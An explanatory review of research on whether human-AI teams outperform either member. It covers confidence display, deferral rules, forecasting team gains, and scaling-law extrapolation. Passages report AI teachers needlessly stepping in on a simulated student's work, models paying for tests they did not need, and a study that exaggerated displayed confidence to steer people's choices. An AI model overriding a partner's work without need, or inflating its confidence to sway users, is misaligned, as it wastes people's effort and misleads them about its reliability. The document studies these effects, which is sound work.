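*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports a clear gain from conversation with a language model. Its main data come from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

The paper uses "synergy" for the gain over the person alone, which was 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. People alone scored 55.5%, so the teams scored about 80% and 72%, and both also beat their better member. If errors were independent, a team that always chose correctly between the person's answer and Llama's would score about 73%. It would be surprising if the Llama teams came this close by selection alone, which suggests that the conversations produced answers that neither partner had alone.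 People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

One-way advice worked less well. In the reanalysed experiment, which had 1,621 participants and three decision tasks, people with AI advice saw an answer and an explanation but could not ask questions. These teams achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available from perfect selection, and on every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. On average, the teams still outperformed both people alone and the AI. When the reanalysis treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, that lead remained on the two sentiment-judging tasks but not on the logical reasoning task.

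People also added value when they ordered stock for a simulated shop. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants play a classroom inventory game based on real sales data. Players had to order enough to meet demand without paying to store too much, and some deliveries arrived late or never came. Each participant played three times, with a different form of help each time. The scores below measure profit on a common scale where higher is better.

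| Who placed the orders | Help received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | None | 0.376 |
| Language model | Formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person | Formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person | Language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model | Formula's recommendation and a person's general guidance | 0.464 |

People who had the model's recommendations beat both the model alone and people without them. They could step in when the model reasoned badly, such as when it failed to notice that an order had been lost. The benefit disappeared when people could only give guidance every four periods, so the result depends on who makes the final decision as well as who is in the team.

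Baek and colleagues compared the distributions of scores and showed that some players did better with the model's help than either they or the model would have done alone. An average gain would not show this, because it could also come from weak players copying the model and strong players ignoring it. Suppose 70% of players score above some level with the model's help, only 20% do so without it, and the model alone does not. Then at least 50% of players must do better with the model than either they or the model would do alone. For the three products in the experiment, this minimum share was between 30% and 60%. The experiment gives little evidence of how large the gain would be for other products.

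### Potential that teams fail to use

In other recent experiments, people could have corrected many of the AI's errors, but the human-AI team did little better than the AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

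The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would score 78.0%. To beat Sonnet alone, a team would need to choose correctly on just over 55% of the items where exactly one of them was right. That is only slightly better than chance, yet the automatic selection rules that Shi and colleagues tested scored on average 0.3 points below the better source. Even that average overstates how well the rules work, because the best rule for each setting was chosen using the test results.

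Giving people help from AI did not solve the problem. In one condition, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short justification. In another, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how often the majority answer was right.

| Help | All items | Items the AI got wrong | Change on items the AI got right |
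|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | |
| Sonnet's three answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

People who saw the AI's answers corrected far fewer of its errors. With Sonnet's help, the share of all items on which only the people were right fell from 12.7% to about 7%, which lowers the ceiling from 78% to about 72%. Error correlation therefore depends partly on how the team works. An AI that shows its answer first may raise the person's accuracy while removing the independent judgment that could have improved on the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues caution that comparing the conditions does not establish cause, but the drop is large enough that some such effect is likely.

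Seeing the correct answer among the three often did not help people. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of the other two was right, people who chose one of the three picked the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they seem to have found that wrong answer convincing in itself.

When people are much less accurate than the AI, even careful combinations add little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were 25.4 points less accurate than the AI on average, and the best combinations beat the AI by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

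### How displayed confidence changes people's choices

When a person and an AI disagree, a person who sees how confident the AI is in each answer may be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Whether this works depends more on how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination) than on its calibration.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out how much discrimination could help. They consider a person who is right with probability *c* on every question and knows how reliable each level of the AI's confidence is. The person should accept the AI's answer when its chance of being right is above *c*. If the AI has an accuracy of *a*, the team's accuracy is

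*c*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

where

*r* = (logit *c* − logit *a*)/*d* − *d*/2

*d* is the difference between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Logit is the log-odds, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The first part of the formula covers questions the person answers without the AI, and the second covers correct AI answers that the person accepts. The AUROC of the AI's confidence is Φ(*d*/√2).

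They then tested people on a task with coloured dots. In each of 100 rounds, a participant watched an animation, guessed which of four colours was most common, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change the guess. The 110 participants were right 55% of the time before seeing the AI's answer. Four versions of the AI were all 66% accurate and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The ideal scores in the table are calculated from the formula.

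| AUROC of AI's confidence | People with the 66% AI | Ideal choice, 66% AI and 55% person | Ideal choice, 80% AI and 70% person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.76 | 69% | 71% | 83% |
| 0.89 | 73% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.99 | 78% | 82% | 92% |

People came within about 4 points of the ideal choice. A fifth AI was 55% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.99, and people who used it also reached 78%. People did better with it than with the AI that was 66% accurate and had an AUROC of 0.89, although it would do worse alone. A developer who compares systems only by accuracy may therefore pick the wrong one for a team.

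Participants saw the right answer after every round, which let them learn how much to trust the AI's confidence. Users of real systems rarely get such feedback. An AUROC of 0.99 is also far above what language models usually achieve. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

Misleading confidence can remove almost all of the benefit of advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where right answers were labelled high and wrong answers low, but by only 2 points where the labels were reversed. People tended to accept wrong answers labelled high and reject right answers labelled low. Fregosi and colleagues call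 the helpful labels "calibrated", but the study varied something closer to discrimination, because the labels ranked right answers either above or below wrong ones.

Calibrated confidence may not be best for people who rely too little on advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou studied four tasks, each with two possible answers, such as judging whether a comment was sarcastic. The advice was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. People were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing the advice and 74% to 77% afterwards. They improved on every task but would have done better by always following the advice. They left their response unchanged about half the time.

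Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model how people respond to advice, then raised the displayed confidence to the level the model predicted would work best. In a new experiment, the exaggerated confidence led to better final answers on all four tasks, because people had been giving too little weight to advice that was usually right. The same exaggeration could do harm if the AI were less accurate than the person. The "AI" advice in these experiments was an average of other people's answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues say the method, which can mislead users, is not suitable for practical use.

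These results help explain why the 2024 review found no significant effect of displaying confidence. Displaying confidence helps when it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and people respond to it sensibly, and many systems in the review may not have met both conditions. Improving calibration alone doesn't ensure that the first is met. When Shi and colleagues rescaled the models' confidence, calibration error fell, but the scores did not necessarily become better at identifying errors.

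### A formula that predicts too much

A formula that predicted a team's accuracy from a few measurements would be very useful to an AI deciding whether to involve a person. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose one and describe their results as tight bounds on what any confidence-based way of combining two answers can achieve:

team accuracy = *A* + *E*Φ((*d* − *κ*)/√2)

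*A* is the accuracy of the better member and *E* is that member's error rate. *d* is the lower of the two members' sensitivities, where sensitivity is how well a member's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *κ*, the correction for correlated errors, equals √2 Φ⁻¹((1 + *ρ*)/2), which is zero when errors are independent.

In the example with an 80% AI and a 70% person, suppose neither member's confidence helps predict who is right, so *d* is zero. If their errors are independent, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. But with no way to tell who is right when they disagree, the team can do no better than follow the AI every time and score 80%. If the errors are independent and *d* is very large, the formula gives 100%, but both members are wrong on 6% of questions, so choosing between their answers can't score more than 94%. If confidence is uninformative and the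 errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 85%, which would require picking the right side in every disagreement.

One could object that an AI with 80% accuracy can't have a sensitivity of zero, because both come from the same signal in the paper's model. If yes and no are equally common and each member uses the best threshold, accuracies of 80% and 70% correspond to sensitivities of 1.68 and 1.05. With these sensitivities, the formula gives 95%, still above the ceiling. Optimally combining two independent signals of these strengths gives a sensitivity of √(1.68² + 1.05²), or 1.98, and an accuracy of Φ(1.98/2), or 84%.

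The formula also conflicts with the paper's argument that a team can't gain when errors are too strongly correlated. The 90% prediction contradicts a correct claim in the proof sketch, that a team can beat its better member only if confidence is informative.

The proposed limit on correlation is doubtful too. Guo and colleagues say that two members with 80% accuracy can gain only if their error correlation is below 0.8. But at a correlation of 0.9, exactly one of them is right on 3.2% of questions, and a team that chooses the right answer in more than half of those cases would beat both members. The correlation alone does not determine whether the members' confidence can guide the team to the right answer that often.

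Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and observed team accuracy on a set of image-recognition tasks. This is weaker support for the theory than it sounds, because teams with accurate members tend to be accurate under almost any theory. The average prediction error was 2.1 points, half the average gain of 4.2 points in the pairs predicted to benefit under the theory. Pairs with more strongly correlated errors gained almost nothing, which fits the theory but also follows from their having fewer disagreements to exploit.

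An AI that relied on this formula would involve people far too often. If an 80% accurate AI is paired with someone who answers by tossing a coin, the formula predicts that the team will be right 90% of the time.

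## How can a system predict the result of working with a person?

An AI system that can involve a person in only some cases may benefit even from a person who is less accurate than the system overall. Suppose an AI reads 80% of X-rays of every kind correctly, while a radiologist reads 95% of chest X-rays and 55% of the rest correctly. If half of the X-rays are of chests, the radiologist's overall accuracy is 75%. Sending the chest X-rays to the radiologist and the others to the AI gives an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

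### When to hand over a case

Nalisnick and colleagues write the deferral rule in terms of what the system can observe about a case, *x*. If all mistakes are equally costly, the system should hand the case over if

P(person is right | *x*) > P(AI is right | *x*)

Averaging the larger of the same two probabilities over all cases gives a forecast of the team's accuracy. If the probabilities contain errors, selection bias makes this forecast too high. Suppose the system and the person each have an 80% chance of being right on every case, so choosing between them gains nothing. If the system's estimates of those chances have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the larger estimate averages 82.8%, and the system forecasts a gain of 2.8 points that doesn't exist.

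Some mistakes are hard for anyone to fix, so the simpler rule of involving a person whenever the AI is likely to be wrong can send them answers they can't correct. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which 144 of 720 answers to check. Half of the 720 were wrong. One method ranked answers by the risk of error, and the other also considered how serious an error was and how easily someone could correct it. Almost all the answers chosen by either method were wrong, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of those chosen by risk, compared with about 102 of those chosen by the second method. The experiment used fixed rules in place of human reviewers, and the second method relied on assumptions about which types of error are correctable, so its advantage may be smaller in practice.

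### When asking has a cost

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, add a cost for the person's time. For each case, their system estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, how the person is likely to respond, and how likely each answer would be to be correct after each possible response. It asks the person if

expected value with the person's response − cost of asking > expected value without it

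For example, suppose an AI estimates that a patient has a 10% chance of having cancer, and a pathologist is right 80% of the time whether or not the patient has it. If all mistakes are equally bad, asking the pathologist is pointless. The AI would answer "no cancer" on its own, with a 90% chance of being right. If the pathologist disagreed, the probability of cancer would rise only to 31%, so the AI would still answer "no cancer".

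Asking the pathologist can be worthwhile if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed cancer as a loss of 10. Without help, the AI should now report cancer, because the expected loss is 0.9, compared with 1 for reporting no cancer. If it asks the pathologist and follows the answer, the expected loss is 0.38, with 0.18 from false alarms and 0.20 from missed cancers. The pathologist's opinion is therefore worth up to 0.52, even though the pathologist is right less often than an AI that always answers "no cancer".

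These calculations need calibrated probabilities, so Wilder and colleagues applied Platt scaling to all three sets of estimates. They report that teams of people and AI outperformed either working alone at classifying galaxies and finding cancer in tissue slides. They also trained the AI together with the rule for when to ask a person, so that the AI could specialize in the cases it would handle itself. This helped most when the AI was too simple to learn the whole task well or when some mistakes were worse than others. The human responses came from existing records, so the tests don't show how people would react to being asked.

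An agent can also decide to hand over a task after it has started. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for this, although the partner is a stronger model instead of a person. Let *q* be the partner's chance of success, *γ* the cost of handing over, *k* the cost of finishing alone and *L* the cost of a wrong answer. If the agent has to choose between finishing alone and handing over now, it should hand over when its own chance of success is below

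*q* − *γ*/*L* + *k*/*L*

Suppose handing a task to a partner costs $20, finishing it alone costs the agent $5, and a wrong answer loses $100. If the partner succeeds 90% of the time, the agent should keep the task only when its own chance of success is above 75%. An agent with a 40% chance that is overconfident by 38 points, as GPT-5.2-Codex was after its repairs, would estimate its chance at 78% and keep the task. Its expected cost would be $65, compared with $30 for handing the task over. Shaikh proves that the extra cost of such decisions is limited by how miscalibrated the agent's estimate is, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a more elaborate decision rule.

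### When the person has the final say

In many workplaces the AI only makes a recommendation, and its forecast has to include how the person will respond. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a person who either accepts the recommendation or solves the task without it. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one costs *β*, and solving the task takes effort worth *λ*. If the person solves tasks correctly with probability *a*, accepting is the better choice when the AI's confidence is at least

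*a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*)

Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The person is right 90% of the time and loses 0.2 points for each task they solve. The threshold for accepting the AI's answer is then 80% confidence. If the AI is 95% confident on half of the tasks and 60% confident on the rest, the person accepts its answers on the first half and solves the second half. An accepted answer earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points on average, and a task the person solves earns 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the team's expected average is 0.75 points per task. The AI alone would average 0.55 and the person alone 0.6, so the AI can predict that the team will do better than either.

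This forecast depends on the AI's calibration. If the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, each is worth 0.4 and the team earns 0.5, which is less than the person would earn alone.

The model also assumes that the person is equally accurate on every task, takes the AI's confidence at face value and always makes the more profitable choice. Experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues showed that people often don't behave this way.

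Bansal and colleagues trained two types of classifier on six datasets to maximise expected team utility, with a simulated person who never made mistakes. They calculated expected utility from the classifier's probabilities for the correct answers. Compared with ordinary training, this method raised expected utility in 10 of the 12 tests but lowered actual utility, calculated from which answers were right and wrong, in 9. For one classifier that predicted patients' deaths, expected utility rose from 0.69 to 0.76 while actual utility fell from 0.80 to 0.77. A measure of team performance based on probabilities can therefore improve while the team's results get worse, even when the simulated person behaves exactly as assumed.

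### How many cases does a forecast need?

Instead of modelling the person, a developer can record how the AI and the team do on the same cases. Suppose that on 200 cases, the team fixes the AI's mistake in 20 (10%) and spoils a correct answer in 12 (6%). The team's gain is 4 percentage points. If *f* is the share of cases fixed, *s* the share spoiled and *n* the number of cases, the standard error of the gain is

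√((*f* + *s* − (*f* − *s*)²)/*n*)

The standard error is 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. The records are compatible with either a large gain or a small loss. If the percentages stayed the same, the developer would need about 380 cases for the interval to exclude zero, and nearly 800 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points.

Testing the AI and the team on the same cases makes the estimate of the difference between them more precise. If the developer had tested them on separate sets of 200 cases each, with accuracies of 80% for the AI and 84% for the team, the interval would be 4 points plus or minus 7.5 instead of plus or minus 5.5.

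Deciding case by case takes even more data, because the developer needs an estimate for each kind of case. If the 200 cases fall into four equal groups, the interval for a group with the same percentages is plus or minus 11 points. Labelled cases for testing the AI alone are fairly easy to reuse, but every joint case takes a person's time. The records may also lose their value when the developer replaces the model or a different person takes over, since the new model or person will make different mistakes.

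An AI's scores when working alone can be a poor guide to how well a team that includes it will do. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 models with partners that were also language models. It scored each model only on tasks the model could solve alone, and scores still fell by 20 to 47 points when a teammate created a problem. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), human participation raised agents' success rate by 8.4 points on average, but some agents did not benefit.

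Differences between people may matter more than differences between models. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reached this conclusion from a study in which 14 three-person teams forecast events, each using one of four language models. With so few teams per model, small or moderate differences between models would be hard to detect.

### What the system can't see

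Even with plenty of joint records, a system can sort cases into groups that are too broad. In the X-ray example, the radiologist is right 75% of the time overall, so an estimate of 75% for every X-ray is calibrated. But that estimate is always below the AI's 80%, so the system never hands a case to the radiologist and misses the possible gain of 7.5 points. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated component that decides who answers makes the best choices if and only if its groups separate the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is better.

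The more specialised the person's expertise, the narrower these groups have to be. If the radiologist were better only at diagnosing a few rare conditions, the system would have to recognise signs of those conditions before handing over the X-ray. A system that could do this for everything the radiologist knew might not need the radiologist's help.

The person may know things the system doesn't. Suppose the radiologist is right about 95% of patients they have treated before and 55% of the others, and the system doesn't know which patients are which. Its best estimate of the radiologist's accuracy is 75% for every patient. More data or recalibration won't improve that estimate, and the system's best policy is to answer every case itself. The radiologist's private knowledge may be the main reason to involve them, but it also prevents the system from predicting when to do so. The system could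 ask the radiologist which patients they know, but that means involving them before deciding who answers.

Merging both answers avoids this difficulty, because the person's answer reflects what they know. But it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a classifier gives one of two labels an 80% probability, and a person who is right 80% of the time chooses the same label. If the two judgments are independent given the true label, the probability rises to 94%. But if the person is looking at the same picture and the classifier has already used all the information in it, the probability should stay at 80%.

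Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this problem in a set of pictures labelled by 145 people. They adjusted a classifier's temperature and merged its probabilities with the people's labels using a formula that assumes independence. The best-calibrated classifier never produced the best merged predictions. It did in another test, with pictures of skin lesions, where the classifier saw only the picture and a simulated person saw only facts such as the patient's age and sex. Improving an AI's calibration is therefore more likely to help a team whose members have different information.

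### No free lunch

A developer without joint records has almost no fixed formula that is guaranteed to combine two calibrated forecasts safely. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions. If a formula that turns two forecasters' probabilities into a decision never does worse than the less accurate forecaster in any setting, it must always follow the same forecaster, except when the other is completely certain.

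The following example, with 150 patients, shows how a sensible formula can fail.

| Patients | AI's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The AI and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 patients to whom the AI gives a 90% probability, 90 are ill, and of the 50 to whom it gives 40%, 20 are ill. The same is true of the doctor. Each of them alone is right about 120 of the 150 patients, or 80%.

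If the person and the system follow whichever of them is more confident, they classify all 20 patients they disagree about as ill. All 20 classifications are wrong, and the team's accuracy drops to 73%. Averaging their two probabilities gives these patients a 65% probability of illness and leads to the same mistakes. But a developer with records of the disagreements would see that these patients are healthy. Classifying them as healthy raises the team's accuracy to 87%.

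Calibration doesn't protect the team because it describes each member's forecasts separately. The AI's 90% is correct on average but far too high when the doctor disagrees. Only forecasts of 0% or 100% are safe, because a calibrated forecaster is never wrong when giving them, and even 95% doesn't carry that guarantee. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one member make the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

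The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that such formulas usually fail. They can do well if the members' errors are independent or if someone has learned how the members behave together. Peng and colleagues argue that developers can't ensure independence between a person and an AI, so joint records are the more practical basis for a guarantee. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that an earlier theoretical analysis of when teams do better treats the quantities it needs as known. In practice a developer has to estimate them, with the sampling errors described above.

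A system can collect joint records while it is in use, but its decisions about which cases to hand over limit what it learns. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that must learn its accuracy from human feedback, which arrives late and only for some cases. If such a system stops handing over one kind of case, it may never get the feedback that would show it is often wrong about that kind.

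### Predicting how a partner will respond

Some systems learn to predict both their own progress and the effect of human help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, 2026) trained a robot that explores tunnels and can ask a remote operator for directions when it gets stuck. Its network estimates how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after the operator steps in, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The network learned from 134 simulated missions, using the area the robot explored on its own and the area it explored after interventions.

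These two estimates help the network learn a shared description of the situation. The network doesn't choose between them directly; a third output decides whether to ask. In simulations and tests with a physical robot, this policy improved exploration and reduced unnecessary requests. It also helped novice operators without making experts do worse.

These results are stronger evidence that the decisions were good than that the forecasts behind them were accurate. The training data show what happened after an operator intervened, but not what would have happened otherwise. If operators tended to step in just before the robot would have freed itself, the network would overestimate the value of their help.

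*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes an image classifier that predicts whether a person would take over and uses that prediction to decide when to ask for help. One network estimates whether the classifier's label is correct, and a second estimates the person's current trust from the classifier's record and the person's past responses. A third uses these two estimates to predict whether the person would take over, and it was right about 83% of the time on held-out records.

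The experiment compared this learned self-assessment with ordinary softmax confidence, using two classifiers that were each 80% accurate. In the first round, which used a simpler rule for asking, teams labelled 95% of 50 images correctly with the learned self-assessment and 90% with softmax. With the learned self-assessment, people left an average of 2.4 of the classifier's mistakes uncorrected, compared with 4.8 with softmax, and took over less often when the classifier was right. Teams again did better in a second round, which used the predictions of trust.

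The experiment had only 16 participants, all from the company that built the system, and it didn't measure how well people would do alone. The uncorrected mistakes account for nearly all of the teams' errors, so people were almost always right when they chose a label. On these clear pictures of animals and vehicles, a person working alone with enough time might have beaten both teams. Better self-assessment helped people decide when to step in, which saves effort, but the results don't show that the team did better than either member would have alone.

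### Language models as judges of their partners

Language models can also reason about a partner's reliability from a written description. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested this with 324 simulated scenarios, such as choosing between two advisers or deciding whether to check a colleague's work. Each scenario has three decisions in a row. The instructions state how reliable the partners are, how that may change and what each action costs, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best action at every step.

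The share of scenarios in which a model made all three decisions correctly ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 96.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The models often paid for tests they didn't need. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before deciding about a replacement, and in 32 of these, no test was worth its price. Across the seven models, that made 224 cases where they should have bought no tests, but they bought 108. In 61 of those cases, neither test could have improved a later decision. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046, but every model except GPT-5.6 Sol paid for it.

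Some models that bought too many tests also neglected information they could get by working with a partner. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more at first but revealed how reliable a partner was. For example, relying on one adviser's route shows whether that adviser was right, while reserving two routes shows only that at least one of them worked. GPT-5.6 Sol made the better choice in all 15 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

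In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far. This corrected four of GPT-6 Luna's six errors but caused three new ones. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from using probabilities badly rather than estimating them badly. Outside the benchmark, a model would usually also have to find out how reliable its partner was. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect result is therefore weak evidence of how well it would predict a real person's performance.

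*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to judge a partner from the partner's work. Four models each acted as a teacher while a simulated student, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, worked on 1,500 problems in mathematics, programming and brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning a few words at a time and could step in once. On average, the teachers stepped in on 90% of the problems, after seeing less than a fifth of the reasoning, even though the student would have solved 43% of the problems without help. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone.

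When Teo and colleagues showed the teachers the student's full reasoning and whether its answer was right, the teachers stepped in on only 54% of the problems and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. They could leave a successful student alone once they knew the outcome, so their difficulty may lie in predicting whether the student will succeed. But Teo and colleagues did not ask the teachers to predict the student's chance of success. The teachers might have expected the student to succeed and stepped in anyway, because developers train such models to be helpful.

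When the teachers stepped in, they changed a wrong answer to a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.4%, a net gain of 20 points. With full information, the gain was 30 points, and they changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.2% of cases. Better predictions of when a partner needs help could therefore improve results considerably, though the full reasoning also gave the teachers more to use in their advice.

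Asking for missing information is a simpler problem, because the agent mainly has to judge what it doesn't know. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes three to five necessary facts from each programming or database task and scores agents on finding the gaps without asking needless questions. Reinforcement learning improved both skills and raised the share of tasks the agents completed, so developers can train at least this part of the judgment.

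### Estimates of time saved

Language models have made many estimates of how much people gain from using AI. In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate, for each one, how long a professional would need for the task without AI and how long the person had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%.

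To check the first kind of estimate, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their working time. Claude couldn't see the code, but it ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own estimates did. The rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. The gap was wider when the correlation was calculated on the logarithms of the times, at 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones, and giving it ten examples with their true times made little difference.

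This check covers only software tasks and only the time without AI, so it doesn't validate the 80% saving. Small errors can change the saving a lot. Suppose Claude estimates that a task would have taken 90 minutes without AI and took 18 minutes with it, a saving of 80%. If the task would actually have taken 60 minutes without AI, and the person spent another 20 minutes checking the result after the conversation, the saving is 37%. Anthropic acknowledges that its method misses work outside the conversation, and that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings.

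In February 2026, the evaluation group METR applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member was active, which it inferred from when they typed messages. Work with the agent appeared 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person.

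METR compared GPT-5's estimates with staff members' estimates for 34 transcripts. The two typically agreed to within a factor of two or three, and the correlation between their logarithms was 0.83. Claude's correlation of 0.46 isn't directly comparable, because Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with recorded times rather than human estimates. GPT-5 could match the staff's estimates closely and share their errors.

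METR regards its results as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain. GPT-5's estimates were usually longer than the staff's. People also used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped, and time saved on such work is worth less than time saved on necessary work. In one person's checked transcripts, work that would have been skipped made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

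Both studies compare work done by a person with AI to the same work done without it. Neither measures what the AI would have achieved alone, so an AI could not use even perfectly accurate estimates of this kind to decide whether to involve a person. The models also made their estimates after the work was done, when they could see how it had gone.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have asked a language model to forecast whether it will do better with a person than alone, and then scored the forecast. Jiang and colleagues came close with a robot that predicts its progress with and without help, but it predicts only the next stretch of a mission, not the team's overall result.

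Such a test would need many teams and enough cases per team. Suppose the true gain over the AI alone varies between teams with a standard deviation of 5 points, and researchers measure each team's gain on 200 cases with a standard error of 2.8 points. Even a model that predicted every true gain perfectly would get a skill score of only about 0.76 against a baseline that always predicts the average gain. With 50 cases per team, its score would fall to about 0.44, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the model was mediocre.

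## How is the gain from further training extrapolated?

Researchers have tested forecasts of further training far more often than forecasts of teamwork with people, because every finished training run provides a result to check a forecast against. They make these forecasts with two numerical methods. A scaling law is a formula that a developer fits to the final results of several runs of different sizes, then uses to predict a larger run before it starts. In learning-curve extrapolation, the developer fits a curve to the first part of a single run and extends it to the end.

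Both methods often predict the loss. For a language model, this is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.5 means the model typically gave that token a probability of about 8%.

### The power law

A common formula is a power law with a floor:

loss = *c* + *aD*^(−*b*)

*D* is the amount of training data, and the developer estimates the other three numbers from finished training runs. The floor *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Each doubling of the data multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 2^(−*b*). If that part is 0.5 and the exponent *b* is 0.3, the first doubling removes about 0.094. This leaves about 0.406, so the next doubling removes about 0.076.

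A slightly different exponent changes the forecast considerably:

| Exponent | Removed by first doubling | Removed by five doublings | Removed by ten doublings | Left above the floor after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.065 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.094 | 0.323 | 0.438 | 0.063 |
| 0.4 | 0.121 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.031 |

After one doubling, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by 0.056, and after five by 0.125. The gap then narrows to 0.094 because all three curves approach the same floor, but the highest forecast is still four times as far above that floor as the lowest. The difference matters even more to a developer with a target loss. Getting to within 0.125 of the floor takes 32 times as much data if the exponent is 0.4, and 1,024 times as much if it is 0.2.

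In practice the floor is uncertain too. Suppose the loss is now 2.5. One law has a floor of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.3, and another has a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.208. They predict the same loss after one doubling and differ by only 0.005 after two, so small runs could hardly distinguish them, but after ten doublings they differ by about 0.10.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *Small-Scale Experiments* when they fitted the same kind of law to independent samples of small runs. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. When the researchers compared two ways of arranging a model's layers, which one looked better at very large sizes depended on whether they assumed that both had the same floor.

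### Fitting a law to small runs

Scaling laws for language models usually include the number of parameters *N* as well:

loss = *c* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

If a developer adds data but keeps the model the same size, the second term does not shrink, so the loss cannot fall below *c* + *a*/*N*^α, a limit that only a larger model can lower.

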